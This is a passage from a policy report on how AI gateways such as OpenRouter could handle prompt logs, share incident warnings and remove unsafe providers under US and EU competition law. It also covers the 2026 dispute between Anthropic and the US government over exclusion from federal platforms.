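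Suppose 100 hosts each keep 1 percent of all prompts, and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year. On average, two hosts are breached each year, exposing 2 percent of the prompts. A single store holding all the prompts, with the same 2 percent chance, has the same average loss, but a breach would expose every prompt. The chance of at least one such breach over ten years is about 18 percent. The thief could also combine each customer's prompts to different models.

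One well-funded log store might be safer than 100 small ones, but it would attract more determined thieves. It would also give courts and governments a single place to demand everyone's prompts. If the hosts also kept their own copies, the central store would only add to the risk.

The gateway can get much of the benefit from a record of dates, user codes and short labels. If the labels "login page," "security email" and "form storage" appeared together under one user code, the gateway could ask the hosts for any text they had flagged. They might have none, since each request looked innocent. The gateway could then start keeping encrypted text for that user alone. It would not have the text of the first three requests, but it might save the fourth. The contract would have to allow this for ZDR customers, and an outside auditor should approve each case, because many of these users will be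 ordinary web developers.

OpenRouter promises some business customers that it will process their prompts only within the EU or only within the United States. Storing logs separately in each region would keep that promise, whereas a single worldwide store would break it. Only user codes and labels would cross the border, and only if customers agreed.

### How other developers hear about incidents

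If one developer's model helps with an attack, its rivals should check whether their own models would do the same, but official reports reach them slowly, if at all.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though its emergency office can share them with state and federal authorities. Competing developers will have to rely on a yearly report, first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York will publish its first summary a year later, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) limits it to anonymized and combined information. A developer could wait almost a year to read about an incident and still not learn which model was involved or how the attack worked.

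Under the EU's code, incident reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The code encourages developers to cooperate on serious risks, which may include agreeing to share information, but its incident rules do not require them to warn each other. Instead, signatories promise to look for incidents involving their own models in sources such as police reports, news stories, research papers and incident databases.

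Anyone can use public incident databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that draws mainly on news reports. It can alert a developer to an attack the press covered, but it would have missed the dangerous script on day 2.

Direct warnings are faster and can include technical details, but the finder has to know whom to tell. Dragos warned the hosts it found leaking, while OpenAI's email to Australia sat in an inbox for a day and a half.

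| Channel | Who hears first | When a rival developer hears |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A state office | In a yearly report |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | At no set time |
| OECD monitor | Everyone | After news coverage |
| Direct warning | Whoever the finder contacts | Within hours, if the finder thinks of it |
| Proposed gateway notice | The gateway | Within 48 hours of the host's discovery |

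A gateway is well placed to warn providers directly because it has a contract with every provider it lists. It could also save them work by using the same incident report form as regulators. The EU already has such a form for the most advanced models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The European Commission (2025) wants the AI Act's incident monitoring to match the OECD's reporting framework where possible.

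Sharing a working jailbreak would help developers test their models, but it could do great harm if one of OpenRouter's 131 providers leaked it. The gateway's first notice could therefore describe only the type of attack and the models affected, and the gateway could send the full prompt to named security staff who need it for testing.

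## Who may write the rules and shut a provider out?

Rules on logs and incident reports bind a provider only if someone can punish it for breaking them, and the strongest punishment a gateway has is to remove the provider. A gateway could write the rules itself, join an association that writes them, follow the terms of a large government buyer, or wait for a regulator to set them.

| Rule-maker | Who controls it | What a provider that refuses can lose | Main legal check |
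|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | Its owner | Sales through that gateway | Few, unless the gateway dominates its market |
| Association of gateways and providers | Members that compete with each other | Sales through every member gateway | Competition law |
| Government buyer | Elected officials and their agencies | Sales to the government | Purchasing law and the constitution |
| Regulator | The legislature that gave it power | The right to sell in that country | The law it enforces, and the courts |

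A host that one gateway removes can keep selling through the others. An association could prevent this by having all its gateways remove the host at once. But agreements among rivals to stop dealing with another company face especially close scrutiny under competition law.

### A gateway choosing its own suppliers

A US company acting alone can generally choose its suppliers for good or bad reasons. The Supreme Court stated this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for companies trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Unlike telephone carriers, gateways have no duty to connect with rivals. When OpenRouter dropped three providers in November 2026, its contracts with them were probably a bigger legal concern than competition law.

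A gateway loses some of this freedom if it becomes dominant. OpenRouter probably carries less than 10 percent of all AI use, but a court might consider a narrower market, such as marketplaces for open-weight models, where its share is much larger.

The gateway must also decide for itself whether to remove a provider. If three large hosts threaten to leave unless it removes a cheaper competitor, and it agrees, a court could treat the removal as a joint boycott, even if the removal notice cites a safety rule.

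### Boycotts: Radiant Burners and Silver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company harmed by one can sue for three times its losses.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) concerned a gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its product twice but never got the seal. According to its complaint, two gas utilities in the association then refused to supply gas for the burner, which made it useless to their customers. The company also said its competitors influenced the tests.

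Lower courts dismissed the case, partly because the public could still buy many other burners. The Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that such a boycott could be illegal even if the victim was too small to matter to the economy. The Court ruled only on the complaint, so it did not decide whether the tests were biased.

An association of gateways would therefore take less legal risk by publishing each endpoint's test results than by ordering its members to drop those that fail. Each gateway could then make its own decision, and customers could see if a lax gateway had ignored the results.

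In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court considered an exclusion without a hearing. Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas that relied on direct telephone lines to larger firms for current prices. In February 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. Silver phoned, wrote and traveled to New York to ask why, but officials told him the exchange did not disclose its reasons. He said one of his firms soon stopped operating as a result.

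The Court called this a group boycott. Federal law made the exchange responsible for policing its market, which might have justified the boycott, but the exchange had given Silver no explanation and no chance to respond. The Court ruled against the exchange without considering whether its reasons were good. It argued that a hearing discourages weak accusations, lets the accused correct one-sided evidence and gives judges a record to review.

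An association of gateways would be in a weaker position than the exchange, because no law asks it to police AI providers.

The Court later became less strict about boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member without a hearing was not automatically illegal. Judges now look more closely at whether the group has market power or controls something its rivals need. A baseline shared by two small gateways would therefore carry fairly low legal risk, while one shared by every large gateway would work better but carry more risk.

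### Biased standards and exclusive deals: Allied Tube and Visa

An association can also harm competition in how it writes a standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. Before its 1980 vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, steel producers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. It lost by 394 to 390.

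In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest steel conduit producer. The company had followed the standards association's voting rules, but the Court held that a private standard also needs safeguards against bias from members who profit by keeping rivals out. According to the earlier appeals court opinion, the jury awarded $3.8 million, which would come to $11.4 million after tripling.

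Packing a vote on an AI baseline could be even easier, because resellers are easy to set up. Large developers might also support requirements that small hosts can't afford, while hosts with weak filters might vote for an easy test. The association could require a year's membership before voting, give each corporate group one vote, and let testers who don't sell AI set the pass mark.

In *United States v. Visa* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld an order ending Visa and Mastercard rules that barred member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. Banks then owned both card schemes, and members could issue both brands. The schemes argued that the rules kept members loyal. The court rejected this argument, partly because banks that issued both Visa and Mastercard had not weakened either scheme.

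A baseline should therefore not forbid providers from selling through gateways outside the association. A provider acting alone could still supply only gateways that meet the baseline. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do this, they would take a much greater legal risk. They could reduce that risk by accepting any gateway that passes a published test, including gateways that compete with their own sales.

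### The EU's guidelines on standards

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a shared standard will normally be lawful if any affected company can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms. Companies must also remain free not to follow it.

A baseline that every member gateway must enforce would fail that last condition. It would not automatically be illegal, but its members would have to be ready to defend it by showing that it brings real benefits, that users receive a fair share of them, that each restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. A rule against selling help with serious crimes should be easier to defend than one requiring every host to buy a particular company's monitoring software.

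The guidelines are more flexible about sustainability standards, which can cover human rights as well as the environment. Such standards may bind the companies that join under certain conditions, but must not force others to join. It is unclear how much of an AI safety baseline would qualify.

### A removal that could survive a challenge

The cases suggest that a careful association or gateway should publish its rules and penalties in advance and, when removing a host, give it enough evidence to respond without revealing the whole secret test. It could show the host ten of the requests the host failed, then retire those ten from the test. An independent reviewer could see the rest. In Silver's case, where the exchange worried about exposing its informants, the Supreme Court similarly suggested limiting the hearing to the parties and necessary witnesses.

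The gateway should also repeat a failed test before removing a host. The sample safety rule allows up to 50 dangerous answers to 1,000 harmful requests. A host with a true failure rate of 4 percent complies, but it will exceed the limit by chance about one time in 20. Requiring a second failure on fresh questions would reduce that to about one in 400.

The punishment should be no broader than the problem:

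| Problem | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| One endpoint narrowly fails twice | Notice, with ten days to reply or fix it | Lower priority, then removal of that endpoint |
| One endpoint gives usable help with weapons | Immediate suspension of that endpoint | Removal of that endpoint |
| A thief is copying prompts at the host | Immediate suspension of all the host's endpoints | Removal of the host |
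| The host cheats on the test | Notice and a hearing | Removal of the host |

Suspending a host immediately conflicts with the principle of hearing it first. A dissenting justice in Silver's case warned that protecting the public might sometimes require swift action. The majority replied that a hearing can be quick when necessary. A gateway could suspend a leaking host within minutes, then hold a hearing within three days that could restore the host's traffic.

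### When rivals agree on limits but not on how to measure them

A public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows how hard it is to agree on a common test. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would need to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure.

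Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

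Both companies were willing to discuss common limits, but any measure will constrain some labs more than others. A safety baseline has the same problem. A host with strong filters but a weak model will want the gateway to test the whole endpoint, while a developer with a well-trained model may prefer to test the model alone. The sample rule tests the whole endpoint, which better reflects what users can obtain.

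Limits on ability would also be harder to defend in court than a baseline on harmful use, because they restrict how good competitors' products may be. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A rule against helping people build weapons leaves providers free to compete on price, speed and almost every aspect of quality.

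### Is there an antitrust exemption?

Congress does not appear to have passed an antitrust exemption for AI safety agreements, but two older laws could help. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a qualifying standards body that notifies the government and later loses an antitrust case over its standards work normally pays only the plaintiff's actual losses, not three times that amount. To qualify, the body needs an open process, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so it would not have helped the steel producers.

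The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary national defense agreements between competitors, and companies that follow an approved one have a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. An agreement to block help with biological weapons might qualify, but a general rule on keeping logs would be harder to justify. This route would give the president considerable influence over the baseline.

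### The government's own gateway

USAi shows how a government might use that influence. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, launched the platform in August 2025 so that agencies could try several leading developers' models for free. GSA decides which models to list, as the operator of a commercial gateway does.

GSA also runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts with sales of more than $52.5 billion in fiscal 2025. FedScoop reported that when GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalogue in 2025, officials linked the decision to preventing "ideological bias" in AI. The conditions for selling AI to the government therefore already went beyond security.

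In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI surveillance could do. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses.

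Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and the catalogue the same day. In its statement, GSA cited Trump's order and criticized "attempts to politicize" national security work, but did not mention a failed test or a security flaw. GSA also ended a deal that had made Claude available across the government, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

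The removal from USAi lasted about five weeks. A California judge paused Trump's order on March 26, and GSA then restored Anthropic to both the platform and the catalogue. The Pentagon's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk led to conflicting rulings under two different laws. The table combines the California order with Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

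| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a security risk under the law? | No | Yes, whatever Anthropic's motives, under a law with a broader definition |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the exclusion | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Why did the Pentagon exclude it? | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
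| Result | Label set aside | Label upheld, 2–1 |

The Pentagon can therefore still bar Claude from its systems and from defense work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

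### Did the exclusion stay tied to safety?

The government had a serious argument about reliability. The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, so it could make a future version refuse military work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) similarly argues that a company can criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military needs certainty about a system it depends on.

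That concern could justify buying from someone else. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and the California judge agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. But the penalties went much further. Trump's order also covered civilian agencies, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with Anthropic, even outside their military work. By the time of the California ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

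The two courts also disagreed about how narrow a punishment should be. The appeals court accepted a "clean break" because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive. A gateway can block a single endpoint, so such a broad response would be harder to justify.

Whichever court is right about the law, GSA removed a provider from a shared platform after a dispute over restrictions the provider considered necessary for safety. The "any lawful use" clause limited what a provider could refuse, whereas a safety baseline sets the minimum it must refuse. The dissenting appeals judge warned that Anthropic's replacement would similarly have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

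Card schemes, like governments, have used their power unevenly. If a government makes a baseline a condition of purchase, the contract should explicitly let providers refuse more than the baseline requires. The government could still buy from a less restrictive provider, but it could not call a provider unsafe just for being stricter.

### What a regulator could add

A regulator could require every gateway in the country to refuse the same unsafe provider, as the FCC does with phone companies. The gateways would face little risk of an illegal boycott claim because they would be following the law. Competitors could still help design the rule. In Allied Tube, the Supreme Court confirmed that companies don't break antitrust law by lobbying for a government rule that hurts their rivals.

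Neither California's nor New York's AI law gives a regulator the power to exclude a provider from gateways. A new law could grant it, but politicians might later press the regulator to exclude a provider for reasons unrelated to safety. The law could reduce that risk by listing the permitted grounds for removal and letting a court pause a removal while the provider appeals. In Anthropic's case, the California judge paused Trump's order after 27 days. That is fast for a court, but a removal lasting that long could still bankrupt a small host that makes most of its sales through gateways.
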